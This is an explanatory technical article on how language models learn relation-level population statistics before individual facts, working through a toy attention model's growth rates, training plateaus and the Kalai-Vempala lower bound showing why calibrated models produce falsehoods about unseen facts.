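# Why language models learn population statistics before individual facts, and how this produces hallucination

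## Facts, guesses and what it means for a model to be confident

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. In pre-training, the first stage of its training, the model processes an enormous body of writing and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to predict each word from the words before it. This stores many facts in the parameters. The finished model also produces hallucinations, which are falsehoods that look just like facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) mentions lawyers who paid a $5,000 fine for legal research that cited court cases a model had made up.

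If you ask a model for the birthplace of someone whose details it has not learned, it will almost always name a real, plausible city, but usually the wrong one. Training has taught it something about birthplaces in general, but not where this person was born. Small models trained only on facts go through this as a distinct stage. They first learn which answers are common for each kind of question, and only later learn which answer belongs to which person.

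### A fact in three parts

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) splits a fact into a subject, a relation and an answer. In the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the subject is France, the relation is "capital" and the answer is Paris. The paper assumes that each pair of subject and relation has exactly one correct answer, which excludes relations such as "city", since France has many cities.

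The population statistics for a relation are how often each answer occurs across all subjects, written p(answer | relation). A model makes a relation-only prediction when it follows these statistics and ignores the subject. For a relation that links people to cities, it gives the same cities with the same probabilities for every person.

Birthplaces are also arbitrary facts, in the sense that Kalai and Vempala give the word: no rule leads from the facts in the training data to the ones that are missing. That 572 is smaller than 120523 follows from a rule that other comparisons can teach. One stranger's birthplace says next to nothing about another's. (Real names do leak a little, since a Finnish surname makes Helsinki likelier. The example below leaves such hints out.)

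A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given "Maria Lind was born in", it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, the program samples one token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a city has a probability even if its name takes up three tokens.

Pre-training grades these predictions with the cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer:

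L = average of [ −ln p̂(correct answer | prompt) ]

The loss is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is 0 if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1, 0.69 nats at a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 nats at 0.01. The loss grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

One more quantity is needed, the entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads:

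H = −Σ p(a | r) ln p(a | r), summed over all answers a to the relation r

A prediction that ignores the subject cannot have an average loss below the entropy of the population statistics. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) call this minimum the no-knowledge baseline in *How do language models learn facts?* and use it as a test. If a model's loss on the people in its training data falls below the baseline, the model must have learned something about individuals.

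### A hundred cities

Suppose there are 100 possible birthplaces, all equally common, and a model has learned only that. It gives each city a probability of 1% for every person, so its loss on the correct city is −ln 0.01 = ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. An answer sampled from the model is wrong 99% of the time.

Unless the model learns who was born where, it can't get a lower average loss than the 4.61 nats that come from giving each of the 100 cities a probability of 1%. Suppose it instead gave Cairo 50% and spread the rest evenly over the other 99. The loss would be 0.69 nats for the one person in a hundred who does come from Cairo and 5.29 for everyone else, so the average would rise to 5.24. Admitting ignorance would also raise the loss. If the model moved 10% of its probability to "a place I don't know", each city would drop to 0.9% and the loss would go up by about 0.1, because the training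 texts always name a city. Kalai and Vempala likewise say in a footnote that a sentence that breaks off to confess ignorance is improbable when the training data contain no such retractions.

The number 100 matches an actual experiment. Zucchet and colleagues trained their models on invented biographies with six attributes, including a university major drawn from a list of exactly 100.

The figures change when answers are unevenly distributed. If half of all people came from one city and the other half were spread evenly over 99 more, the entropy would be 2.99 nats. A guess sampled from that distribution would be right about a quarter of the time, and always naming the most common city would be right half the time. Guesses from population statistics are mostly wrong only where many answers are about equally common, as with birthdays and, to a lesser degree, birthplaces.

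The 100-city model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often claims are true. It assigns 1% to each claim of the form "this person was born in Nairobi", and 1% of those claims are true. Kalai and Vempala show how little calibration requires with the example of a weather forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day. The forecaster is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Likewise, relation-only prediction gives the same city probabilities for every person, so it doesn't help identify where a particular person was born.

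The forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It has perfect calibration and no discrimination. In the 100-city model, a correct guess has the same 1% confidence as a wrong one, so no threshold could filter out the wrong guesses and keep the correct ones. Even with partial discrimination, filtering out errors can remove many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate, and to reduce its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, they had to discard 52% of the correct ones.

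### Sounding sure and being sure

When the 100-city model writes "Maria Lind was born in Nairobi", a reader would call the sentence confident because it has no "perhaps" in it, even though the model assigned "Nairobi" a probability of 1%.

A model can be working normally when it states a birthplace flatly, even though its probability is spread over a hundred cities. It learned the flat wording from biographies in its training text, which state birthplaces that way. Sampling then picks one city, and the output doesn't show the other ninety-nine.

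Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, open with a live case. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large openly available model, for the birthday of the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Any one of these replies would pass for a recollection, while the three together suggest a distribution with its weight scattered over the calendar. (Three draws cannot show how scattered, and DeepSeek-V3 had been through further training after pre-training, so the case illustrates the gap between wording and probability better than it illustrates where the gap comes from.)

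"Confident" has two senses when applied to a language model. The first is how certain an assertion sounds to a reader who goes by hedges such as "possibly", which *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) calls decisiveness. The second is the probability that the model gives the answer. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) estimates this probability by sampling repeatedly and checking whether the answers agree, and reports that the Gemini and GPT models of the day did poorly at matching their words to it.

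Repeated sampling can't reveal a model's uncertainty if the program always takes the most probable token instead of drawing at random, as many programs do. A model that gave Cairo a probability of 1.1% and everything else slightly less would then name Cairo every time, for every stranger, and its answers would be as consistent as those of a model that knew the answer. Telling the two apart requires looking at the probabilities themselves, which is easy in a small experimental model but often impossible from outside a commercial one.

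A model is overconfident, in the probability sense, when it assigns an answer a higher probability than the answer's chance of being right. The 100-city model is not overconfident by this standard, because it assigns 1% to answers that are right 1% of the time. Its answers are still worded as established facts.

### Three uses of "hallucination"

The word "hallucination" has the same problem. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They propose reserving the word for confident errors, and they count a response as confident if its wording does not explicitly express uncertainty. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to combine the competing definitions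 into one, inaccurate internal modelling of the world that becomes visible to the user. Each evaluation must specify which "world" it uses as the reference. That choice matters for the 100-city model, which is perfectly accurate about the population but has no information about Maria Lind.

Three narrower uses matter most for how models learn facts.

Nichani and colleagues apply the word "hallucination" to a stage of training in which their toy model's output approximates the population statistics and does not depend on the subject. Asked for the capital of France, the model gives the capital of a random country, and they view this as hallucination because the answer is plausible but incorrect. The 100-city model behaves the same way.

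Zucchet and colleagues define hallucination as overconfidence on held-out subjects, invented people who never occur in the training data. They detect it as a loss above the no-knowledge baseline. Suppose that, given an unknown name, a model puts 90% probability on one arbitrary city and spreads the remaining 10% over the other 99. Its loss averages 6.8 nats, compared with a baseline of 4.6.

Kalai and Vempala set up an idealised world of plausible claims, each either true or false, and define every claim that is not a fact as a hallucination, regardless of its wording or probability. They give a lower bound on the rate at which a calibrated model generates such claims.

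| Prediction for an unknown person | Loss | Wrong answers | Relation-only guess? | Overconfident on held-out subject? | False statements generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on each of 100 cities | 4.6 nats | 99% | Yes | No | 99% |
| 90% on one arbitrary city | 6.8 nats | 99% | No | Yes | 99% |

These two models differ in their loss, but not in how often they are wrong. If the true city is equally likely to be any of the hundred, a guess made without knowing anything about the person is right 1% of the time, however the model distributes its probability.

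The two papers can both be right about when hallucination occurs because they use the word for different things. Nichani and colleagues use it for a guess that matches the population statistics, which the model makes before it learns individual facts and stops making as it learns them. Zucchet and colleagues use it for a departure from those statistics, and report that it starts when the model begins to acquire individual facts. The lower bound can be misread in a similar way. It concerns how many falsehoods a calibrated model generates, so finding no overconfidence in an experiment does not refute it, nor does finding a lot confirm it.

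The most useful default is to define a hallucination as a plausible but false answer, and to note where a study depends on a narrower definition.

### Where a network keeps its facts

To understand why a model learns to guess before it learns the fact, we need some idea of how a network stores facts. The network is usually thought of as an associative memory, a weight matrix or small network that stores pairs of items and returns the second when given the first. The concept goes back through the Hopfield networks of 1982 to work on conditioning in animals. Zucchet and colleagues describe a line of research since 2021 which finds that the feed-forward layers of language models act as associative memories.

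The simplest version is a sum. Represent each input x by a vector e(x) of length 1 and each output y by a vector u(y). The outer product u(y)e(x)ᵀ is a matrix that returns u(y) when multiplied by e(x). Add up one such matrix for every pair:

W = Σ u(f(x)) e(x)ᵀ, where f(x) is the output that belongs to x

Multiplying W by e(x) gives the vector of the right output plus some interference from the other pairs. The interference is weak because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and the program picks the output that matches best. Nichani and colleagues prove that a matrix with d rows and d columns can hold on the order of d² pairs this way, up to logarithmic factors, if no two inputs share an output. A two-layer network can store a number of pairs roughly proportional to its number of parameters, even when inputs share outputs. This matters for birthplaces because many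 people are born in the same city.

Such a memory can produce a guess without any entry for the person. If it pairs the relation "birthplace" with the sum of the vectors for all the cities, it gives a relation-only prediction. Unlike a database, it also has no built-in way to report that it has no record of Maria Lind. Multiplying the matrix by a vector it has never stored still gives a vector, which the model turns into probabilities over cities as usual.

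A network like this could in principle learn the population statistics and the individual facts together, and the facts lower the loss much further. Why does it learn to guess from the statistics first? And once it has learned the facts, does it stop guessing, or does it still guess for every name missing from the training data?

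## A toy model that provably learns the relation before the subject

Nichani and colleagues prove that a very small model learns population statistics before it learns any individual fact. A few equations describe its entire training and explain this order. The word for a relation occurs in far more training examples than any one subject's name, and in this kind of network a modest difference in frequency grows into a huge difference in what the model has learned.

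### The task

To make each training example, Nichani and colleagues pick a subject and a relation, such as France and "capital", and place them at two random positions in a short string of tokens. They fill the remaining positions with random noise tokens, add a marker for the end of the prompt, and append the correct answer, Paris. The model has to predict the answer from everything before it, so it must find the subject and relation among the noise and have stored the fact.

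The task has S subjects, R relations and at most D possible answers per relation. No answer may belong to two relations. Capitals and presidents satisfy this rule, since no capital is also a president. The way the model stores facts depends on this rule.

Their experiment on the order of learning used S = 16, R = 4 and D = 8, which gives 64 facts and 32 answers. The calculations below use the same numbers and assume that all facts are equally common and that each answer is correct for exactly two of the 16 subjects.

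### How the model scores an answer

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, pass information between positions in a text through an operation called attention. It gives each token in the prompt a weight and adds up the tokens' contributions in proportion to those weights. Nichani and colleagues analyse a simplified version of a single attention operation, or head. They use linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the step that normally turns the raw weights into positive numbers adding up to 1. They also set the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens, at right angles to one another, so that learning about one token does not disturb the others.

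With these simplifications, the score of an answer a is a plain sum:

score(a) = Σ v(a, z) · k(z), summed over the tokens z in the prompt

The key-query weight k(z) sets how much attention the token z gets. The output-value weight v(a, z) sets how much z raises or lowers the score of answer a. The model turns the 32 scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

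If the prompt contains France and "capital", the score of Paris is v(Paris, France) · k(France) plus v(Paris, capital) · k(capital), plus whatever the noise tokens and the end marker contribute. The model has no weight for the combination of France and "capital", so it can only add what it has learned about France to what it has learned about capitals.

### Why the relation's weights grow first

Training starts with all weights tiny and every answer at the same score, so each of the 32 answers gets a probability of 1/32. Nichani and colleagues then apply gradient flow, an idealised form of training in which the weights move continuously in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For each token z the equations are:

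rate of change of v(a, z) = k(z) · g(a, z)

rate of change of k(z) = Σ v(a, z) · g(a, z), summed over the answers a

Here g(a, z) = f(z) · [ p(a | z) − p̂(a | z) ], where f(z) is the share of prompts that contain z, p(a | z) is how often a is the correct answer in those prompts, and p̂(a | z) is the average probability the model gives a in them. So g measures how wrong the model still is about a when z is present, scaled by how often z occurs.

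The size of k(z) sets how fast v(a, z) changes, and the size of v(a, z) sets how fast k(z) changes. Two quantities that drive each other like this grow exponentially. Early in training the model's predictions are still close to uniform, so g barely changes, and the exponential rate is simply the length of g as a vector over the 32 answers:

growth rate for z = f(z) · ‖ p(· | z) − uniform ‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Tokens therefore grow quickly if they are common and if they narrow down the answer.

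Each relation occurs in a quarter of the prompts and has eight possible answers, each with a probability of 1/8. Its distance from uniform is √(1/8 − 1/32), or 0.306, and multiplying by 1/4 gives a growth rate of 0.077. Each subject occurs in one prompt in sixteen and has four possible answers, one for each relation. Its distance from uniform is larger, √(1/4 − 1/32) or 0.468, but multiplying by 1/16 gives a growth rate of 0.029.

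| | One relation | One subject |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts that contain it | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Answers it leaves possible | 8 | 4 |
| Distance from uniform | 0.306 | 0.468 |
| Growth rate | 0.077 | 0.029 |
| Lowest loss when predicting from it alone | ln 8 = 2.08 nats | ln 4 = 1.39 nats |

In general the rates are √(1−1/R)/(R√D) for a relation and √(1−1/D)/(S√R) for a subject.

In the last row of the table, a model that knew only the subject would have a lower loss than one that knew only the relation. The toy model still learns the relation first, because each relation occurs four times as often as each subject. So we can't explain the order by saying that the model learns the more useful clue first.

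The two rates differ by a factor of only 2.6, but the growth is exponential, and every weight in the experiment began at just 0.00001. By the time a relation's key-query weight has grown ten-thousandfold, to 0.1, a subject's has grown about 22-fold, to 0.0002. A token's effect on the score is a product of two such weights, so the relation's effect is then more than a hundred thousand times the subject's.

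None of this would happen if the model had a single weight for each pair of token and answer. Each weight would at first grow at a constant speed instead of exponentially, and the relation's effect would be 2.6 times the subject's from the start. The loss would fall without a long pause in the middle.

Noise tokens stay small in this calculation because they occur equally often with every answer, which makes their distance from uniform zero. The same is true of the end marker, although it is in every prompt. If some answers were more common overall, the end marker's distance from uniform would be above zero, and by the same formula the model might learn the overall frequency of each answer before it learned anything about relations.

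### Checking the rates against the proof

Nichani and colleagues derive the same growth rate for relations. In a lemma in their appendix, they show that the time a relation's weights need to leave the neighbourhood of zero is inversely proportional to this rate, f(r) · ‖ p(· | r) − uniform ‖.

The proof only puts an upper bound on the rate for subjects. The bound is 2/S, which is 0.125 for 16 subjects. This is about four times the directly calculated rate of 0.029, because the proof replaces the subject's distance from uniform, 0.468, with the upper limit of 2. The bound is also higher than the relation's rate of 0.077, so with only 16 subjects it can't rule out that the subjects' weights grow first. The direct calculation does rule this out, but the theorem needs many more subjects to do so.

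The direct calculation needs more than R√((D−1)/(R−1)) subjects, the number at which the two formulas give equal rates. For four relations with eight answers each, that number is about 6. A relation can't have more answers than there are subjects, so any such task has at least eight subjects, which is enough.

The order can flip if there are fewer subjects than relations. With 4 subjects, 16 relations and 4 answers per relation, the rates are 0.030 for a relation and 0.054 for a subject, so the model learns the subject first. If asked for the capital of France, it would name something that is true of France, perhaps its president. Nichani and colleagues note that the intermediate stage can look different unless subjects greatly outnumber relations. Facts about people easily meet this condition, since there are vastly more people than kinds of question to ask about them.

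### The plateau

As a relation's weights grow, the model's predictions approach p(answer | relation). The error attached to the relation then shrinks to zero, and its weights settle. The error attached to the subjects is still large, but the equations multiply it by the subjects' own weights, which are close to zero. The model therefore barely changes, and the loss stays at ln 8, the no-knowledge baseline for eight equally common answers.

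Meanwhile, the subjects' weights are still growing at the same exponential rate. Averaged over the four relations, the model's predictions for a given subject remain uniform across all 32 answers, so the subject's error is the same as at the start, and learning the relations hasn't changed how fast the subjects' weights grow. In the equations' units of time, the relations' key-query weights reach 0.1 at about 130 and the subjects' at about 340. This growth isn't visible in the loss curve until the subjects' weights are large enough to change the predictions, and then the loss drops.

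### How the subject singles out one answer

Once the subjects' weights are large, the model can identify the correct answer by adding two partial clues. The relation "capital" raises the scores of eight capitals. The subject "France" raises the scores of Paris and of France's answers under the other three relations. Only Paris gets both increases, so it has the highest total score.

Suppose each clue adds 5 to every score in its set. Paris then has a score of 10. The seven other capitals and the three other answers about France each have 5, and the remaining 21 have 0. Exponentiating gives Paris a probability of 94%. If each clue adds 10 instead, Paris gets 99.95%. Larger weights can bring the loss as close to zero as one likes, even though the model has no weight for "France and capital" together.

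The rule about separate answer sets matters because the sum can fail when two relations share answers. Suppose birthplace and place of death share the same cities, and one person was born in Oslo and died in Lima, while another was born in Lima and died in Oslo. The sum cannot get all four facts right. To get the first person right, "birthplace" has to favor Oslo over Lima more than "place of death" does, but the second person requires the opposite. A transformer with more layers can combine subject and relation before it looks up the answer, but the simplified model can't.

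### What the theorems state

Nichani and colleagues formalize the argument in two theorems. Both assume linear attention, orthogonal embeddings, separate answer sets and gradient flow on the exact average loss over all possible prompts. They also assume that every output-value weight starts at a small number α and every key-query weight starts at α√(|A|+1), where |A| is the number of answers.

By Theorem 5, the loss converges to zero. The proof uses the fact that every wrong answer is missing from the subject's set, the relation's set, or both. If a wrong answer still had a noticeable probability, training would still be pushing down the corresponding weight. So once all the gradients are nearly zero, every wrong answer must have a probability near zero.

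The gradient for v(a, France) contains the factor k(France), so it would also vanish if k(France) were zero, and the model could get stuck without learning the fact. The special start prevents this. For each token, k² minus the sum of the squared output-value weights stays constant under gradient flow. This difference starts at α², so k never falls below α.

**Theorem 6** concerns the order of learning. It needs three more assumptions:

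- All pairs of subject and relation are equally common.
- There are at least 8R√(2D) subjects.
- There are at least 4R√(2D)T different noise tokens, where T is the length of the prompt.

Given these, for any sufficiently small error ε one can choose a starting scale α and a time limit T* with two properties. Up to T*, the weights of every subject and every noise token stay below √α. And at some moment before T*, the model's prediction on every prompt comes within ε of the population statistics for the relation in that prompt:

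Σ ( p(a | r) − p̂(a | prompt) )² ≤ ε², summed over all answers a

So at some point in training, the model predicts almost entirely from the relation. Nichani and colleagues call this stage hallucination. The theorem does not establish how long it lasts.

The theorem's constants are also too extreme to use in practice. The appendix's formula for α is a sufficient condition, but a very conservative one. For 32 answers, it gives a starting value with more than a billion billion zeros after the decimal point. The theorem is best read as describing the limit of ever smaller starting weights, and experiments have to test whether the same thing happens with ordinary ones.

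### The measured loss curves

Nichani and colleagues trained the linear-attention model on 16 subjects and 4 relations, with 8 answers per relation, and initialized all weights at 0.00001. The loss began at ln 32, or 3.47 nats, which is the loss of a uniform guess over all 32 answers, so a sampled answer was right one time in 32. The loss then fell to ln 8, or 2.08 nats, and plateaued there before falling to zero. On the plateau, the model predicted from the relation alone, and a sampled answer was right one time in eight.

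They also plotted a "relation-only loss", which counts any answer of the right kind as correct. For a question about France's capital, probability on Rome counts as much as probability on Paris. This loss measures whether a model has learned what kind of answer to give, separately from whether it has learned the correct answer.

Theorem 6 requires at least 128 subjects when R = 4 and D = 8, but the experiment had 16, so it does not strictly test the theorem. It is better evidence for the underlying explanation, because the growth rates predict that the model learns the relation first even with 16 subjects, as happened in the experiment.

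A second experiment removed the two main simplifications by using a single attention head with the usual softmax and random embeddings that overlap slightly. The relation-only loss again dropped to zero while the total loss was still large, so this model also went through a stage of giving the right kind of answer but not the correct one. The growth-rate calculation doesn't apply directly to softmax attention, but the similar result suggests that the order of learning doesn't depend on omitting the softmax.

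### What the proof leaves out

In the proof, every training step uses the exact average over all possible prompts, so each step covers all 64 facts, which Theorem 6 assumes are equally common. No fact is rare and no subject is missing from the training data, so the model has learned every fact by the end of training.

Real training data are nothing like this, and the growth-rate formula suggests what would change. A subject's growth rate is proportional to how often it occurs, so a subject that is ten times rarer should take about ten times as long to learn. If training stops after the model has learned the common subjects but before it has learned the rare one, it will still guess about the rare one. For a subject that never occurs, the growth rate is zero, so its weights stay where they started and the model keeps answering from the relation alone, however long it trains on other subjects.

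That last prediction relies on orthogonal embeddings, which keep the new subject separate from the ones the model has learned. With overlapping embeddings, an unfamiliar name partly resembles many familiar ones, so the weights trained for those names also affect its scores. In that case, the toy model gives no reason to expect the result to still match the population statistics.

### Random embeddings and limited data

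*Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumptions of orthogonal embeddings and unlimited data, but uses a simpler task. The prompt is a string of L tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of V. One token carries a marker, and the correct answer depends only on that token, with a different answer for each token in the vocabulary. The model has to learn to attend to the marked token and to store V associations between tokens and answers.

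The proof covers only three steps of training. The first step adjusts the output-value weights slightly, the second adjusts attention, and the third adjusts the output-value weights again. Attention is the difficult part, because once it reliably selects the marked token, only a simple classification problem remains.

Random embeddings make attention harder to learn because the tokens' vectors overlap, so an update meant for one token also affects others. A finite sample adds chance correlations between the noise tokens and the answers. Vural and colleagues compare the size of the useful signal in the gradient with the size of these disturbances. For a model without extra layers after attention, they find that the embeddings need a number of dimensions d that satisfies, up to logarithmic factors:

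d² ≥ max( V, V^(2/3) · L^(8/3) / N^(4/3) )

The first term is the capacity needed to store the associations. The second is the extra capacity needed to learn them from noisy examples. It falls as the number of training examples, N, rises, so more data can make up for a smaller model. When prompt length was about equal to vocabulary size, the number of parameters needed grew roughly as V^2.02 with N near V log V. Increasing N to V^1.5 lowered the exponent to 1.42, compared with a theoretical value of about 1.3.

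Vural and colleagues also trained the same model for 16 passes over the data with Adam, a standard training algorithm. Longer training improved the exponents considerably. The trade-off between data, model size and prompt length remained, but the three-step formula no longer gave the right numbers for it.

These results make it more plausible that a transformer can learn factual recall under realistic conditions. They are less informative about the order of learning, because a single token determines the answer. The model has no separate relation to learn first, so there is no stage of relation-only prediction. Vural and colleagues also require N to be at least about V log V, which is enough for every token to appear at least once, so their data, though finite, leave no facts unseen. Neither proof covers how rare or missing facts affect the order of learning.

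### Strong patterns first in deep linear networks

The explanation by growth rates is a special case of a more general theory, which Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) developed in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* to explain how children acquire concepts. Their networks learn which properties belong to which items, for instance that a canary can fly and an oak has bark.

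A deep linear network multiplies its input by two or more weight matrices in a row, with nothing in between. It can't represent anything that a single matrix couldn't, but it learns differently. Saxe and colleagues break the correlations between items and properties into separate patterns, each with a strength s. In one of their examples a strong pattern separates animals from plants, and weaker ones separate birds from fish and trees from flowers. If all weights start small, and the inputs are uncorrelated, the network learns each pattern along its own curve:

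a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / ( e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀ )

Here a(t) is how much of the pattern the network has learned at time t, a₀ is the small value it starts from, and τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. a(t) stays near zero for a long time, then rises quickly and levels off at s, the strength of the pattern. Learning the pattern takes about (τ/s) · ln(s/a₀), so a pattern twice as strong takes roughly half as long.

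If two patterns have strengths 2 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the stronger one is half learned after 1.9 units of τ, when the weaker one has reached only 4% of its final strength. In a network with a single matrix, each pattern instead approaches its final strength as 1 − e^(−t/τ), whatever that strength is, so the two patterns are always equally far along and both are half learned after 0.7 units.

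As in the factual-recall model, the growth comes from a product of two weights that both begin near zero. Here, a pattern's strength takes the place of frequency and distance from uniform. The relation is the strong pattern because it recurs across many examples.

Saxe and colleagues also link the pauses between steps to a kind of error. Children can firmly believe false things about the world during long periods without apparent progress, and the networks produce comparable illusions between rapid transitions. The resemblance to a language model on its plateau is real but limited, because these networks minimise squared error and output numbers for properties, so their mistakes are not samples from a probability distribution. The mechanism that makes them learn strong patterns before weak ones does carry over to language models.

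### From single words to longer contexts

Transformers trained on text show a similar progression. Researchers usually describe it with n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. A unigram model predicts the next token only from how common each token is. A bigram model predicts it from the token before it, and a trigram model from the two tokens before it.

*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) tracked how closely the predictions of several language models matched unigram and bigram statistics during training. The predictions first moved towards the unigram frequencies. They then moved away from these while continuing to approach the bigram probabilities, and later moved away from those too as they became more detailed.

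*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) gives step counts for the later part of this progression in one small language model. After about 900 training steps, the model's predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best possible match to the bigram statistics. Between then and step 6,500, the model became much better at predicting common sequences of three and four tokens.

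Artificial tasks show the plateaus more cleanly. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), small transformers learned to predict sequences in which each token depended on the previous two. The loss had long plateaus separated by sudden drops, and the model's behaviour matched a unigram, then a bigram and finally a trigram strategy. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) traces a similar change to individual attention heads. On the first plateau, both heads attended to the previous token, so the model worked as a bigram predictor. Later, one head shifted to the token before that, and the model became a trigram predictor. The paper argues that the simpler solutions are near-stationary points, where the gradient almost vanishes. The relation-only stage is also near-stationary, because the relations' errors are gone and the subjects' weights are still tiny.

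These two artificial tasks differ from factual recall because their statistics change from one sequence to the next, so the model has to infer them from the prompt and can't store them in its parameters. The tasks are evidence that transformers pass through simple solutions on the way to better ones, but not that transformers store facts in any particular order.

The experiments on ordinary text are closer to the birthplace example, although none of them measured facts about individuals. In "Maria Lind was born in", the words that express the relation come right before the answer, and the name comes earlier. A model that has learned only bigrams and trigrams can use "born in" but not "Maria Lind", so it can predict a place but can't base the prediction on whose birthplace it is.

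## Why a calibrated model must produce falsehoods about facts it has not seen

In the toy model, the wrong answers stop after enough training because the training data contain all 64 facts. Real training data leave out most people's birthplaces, and more passes over the same text can't supply them. Kalai and Vempala start from these missing facts. They consider a procedure that takes in a collection of true documents and returns a probability distribution over documents, without assuming a network, attention or gradients. They prove a lower limit on how often that distribution produces a falsehood.

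### Claims that no rule predicts

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" gives the example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well. But a program that writes a whole post like this by making one good prediction after another will nearly always describe a lunch that never happened.

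Kalai and Vempala describe an idealised world of true and false claims, such as every combination of person, dish, restaurant and date. A source produces documents that each contain at most one claim, and never a false one. The share of documents that state the claim y is p(y). The training data are n documents drawn independently from this source. Without a prompt, the trained model generates a document stating y with probability g(y), summed over all the ways to word y. Its hallucination rate is the total probability that g assigns to false claims.

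These conditions are much better than real ones. The training data contain no errors, the world doesn't change, and nobody asks trick questions, so any falsehoods the model still produces have a purely statistical cause.

### Estimating what the training data left out

The missing mass is the probability that the next document from the source states a fact that the training data don't contain. Calculating it exactly requires knowing the source's probability distribution, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it from a sample alone, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that occur exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples.

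A model's training data might contain ten sentences about birthplaces: three about Ana, two about Boris, and one each about Carla, Deng, Emil, Fatou and Goran. Five of the ten sentences state a fact that occurs only once, so the singleton rate is 50%. By this estimate, about half of all further sentences from the same source will be about someone new.

To see why this works, we can remove one of the ten sentences at random. The other nine still contain its fact if it was about Ana or Boris, but not if it was about any of the other five people, so the removed sentence is new to the remaining nine half the time. All ten came independently from the same source, so the removed sentence is no different from a fresh one. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, gives the exact result that, on average, the singleton rate among n + 1 draws equals the missing mass after n draws.

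Ten sentences are far too few for a reliable estimate. Kalai and Vempala use earlier results showing that, for any source, the singleton rate in n examples is within about 7.3/√n of the missing mass with 99% certainty. This margin is 7.3 percentage points for 10,000 examples and 0.7 for a million.

Even a training set that covers much of the web can contain facts that occur only once, such as the unremarkable details in the minutes of public meetings. Kalai and Vempala, who give this example, note that in many natural distributions a constant share of the items occurs exactly once, however large the sample grows. Duplicates are a more serious problem, because the estimate assumes independent draws. If someone copied every training document once, no fact would occur exactly once, so the singleton rate would fall to zero while the missing mass stayed the same. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge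 that real training data contain duplicates, although the people who assemble the data work hard to remove them.

### Calibration for a model that writes

Kalai and Vempala need a definition of calibration for models that write documents. Such a model chooses its own claims, whereas a weather forecaster gives a probability for an event that someone else names.

A model is calibrated if its distribution g can be obtained by sorting all the claims into groups and replacing each claim's true probability p(y) with the average for its group. A perfect model, where g equals p, is calibrated because each claim can have its own group. A useless model that gives every claim the same probability is also calibrated, because all the claims can share one group.

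Suppose four facts each appear in 20% of a source's documents, and two more each appear in 10%. Another 198 claims are false and never appear. A model has seen only the first four facts. It gives each of them a probability of 20% and groups the other 200 claims together, since its training data doesn't distinguish them. The true probabilities in that group add up to 20%, so the model gives each claim in it 0.1%. This model is calibrated, but it states a falsehood 19.8% of the time and an unseen fact 0.2% of the time.

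Miscalibration measures the distance from this ideal. To calculate it, we group the claims by the probability that the model gives them, average p within each group, and take half the sum of the absolute differences between g and those averages, which gives a number between 0 and 1. (For most of their results, Kalai and Vempala also pool claims with similar probabilities.) If the model in the example gave each of the four seen facts 25% and everything else nothing, it would never state a falsehood. But its probabilities would be 5 points too high for each seen fact and 0.1 points too low for each of the 200 others, so its miscalibration would be 20%.

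This definition of calibration applies to claims, not tokens. The distinction matters because a model, such as a trigram model, can be calibrated about the next word and still write gibberish. However, calibration over claims is hard to measure for a large model because each claim can be worded in a huge number of ways.

### The bound and why it holds

With a probability of at least 99%, and for any learning algorithm whatsoever:

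hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 · (number of facts / number of falsehoods) − 7/√n

The proof relies on reordering events. Normally, the facts are fixed first, the source then produces the training data, and the algorithm produces a model from that data. The probabilities are the same if we draw the training data first, run the algorithm, and only then choose which unseen claims are true, according to the probabilities given the training data. In this order, the model is already fixed when we choose which unseen claims are true.

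A calibrated model gives unseen claims about as much total probability as the source does, and this total is the missing mass. The model has no information about which of those claims are true, so if facts are rare among them, almost all of that probability lands on falsehoods. Estimating the missing mass by the singleton rate adds an error term of 7/√n. The factor of 300 arises because the proof first shows that the shortfall is small on average, and turning that average into a 99% guarantee multiplies it by a large number.

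The first of the bound's three assumptions is that falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. If they didn't, blind guesses would often be right, as they are with yes-or-no questions. For lunches, a thousand dishes and a thousand restaurants give about a million wrong combinations for every right one, so the third term is only 0.03 percentage points. Birthdays have only 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the third term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points. This version of the bound therefore guarantees nothing about birthdays unless the singleton rate is above 82%.

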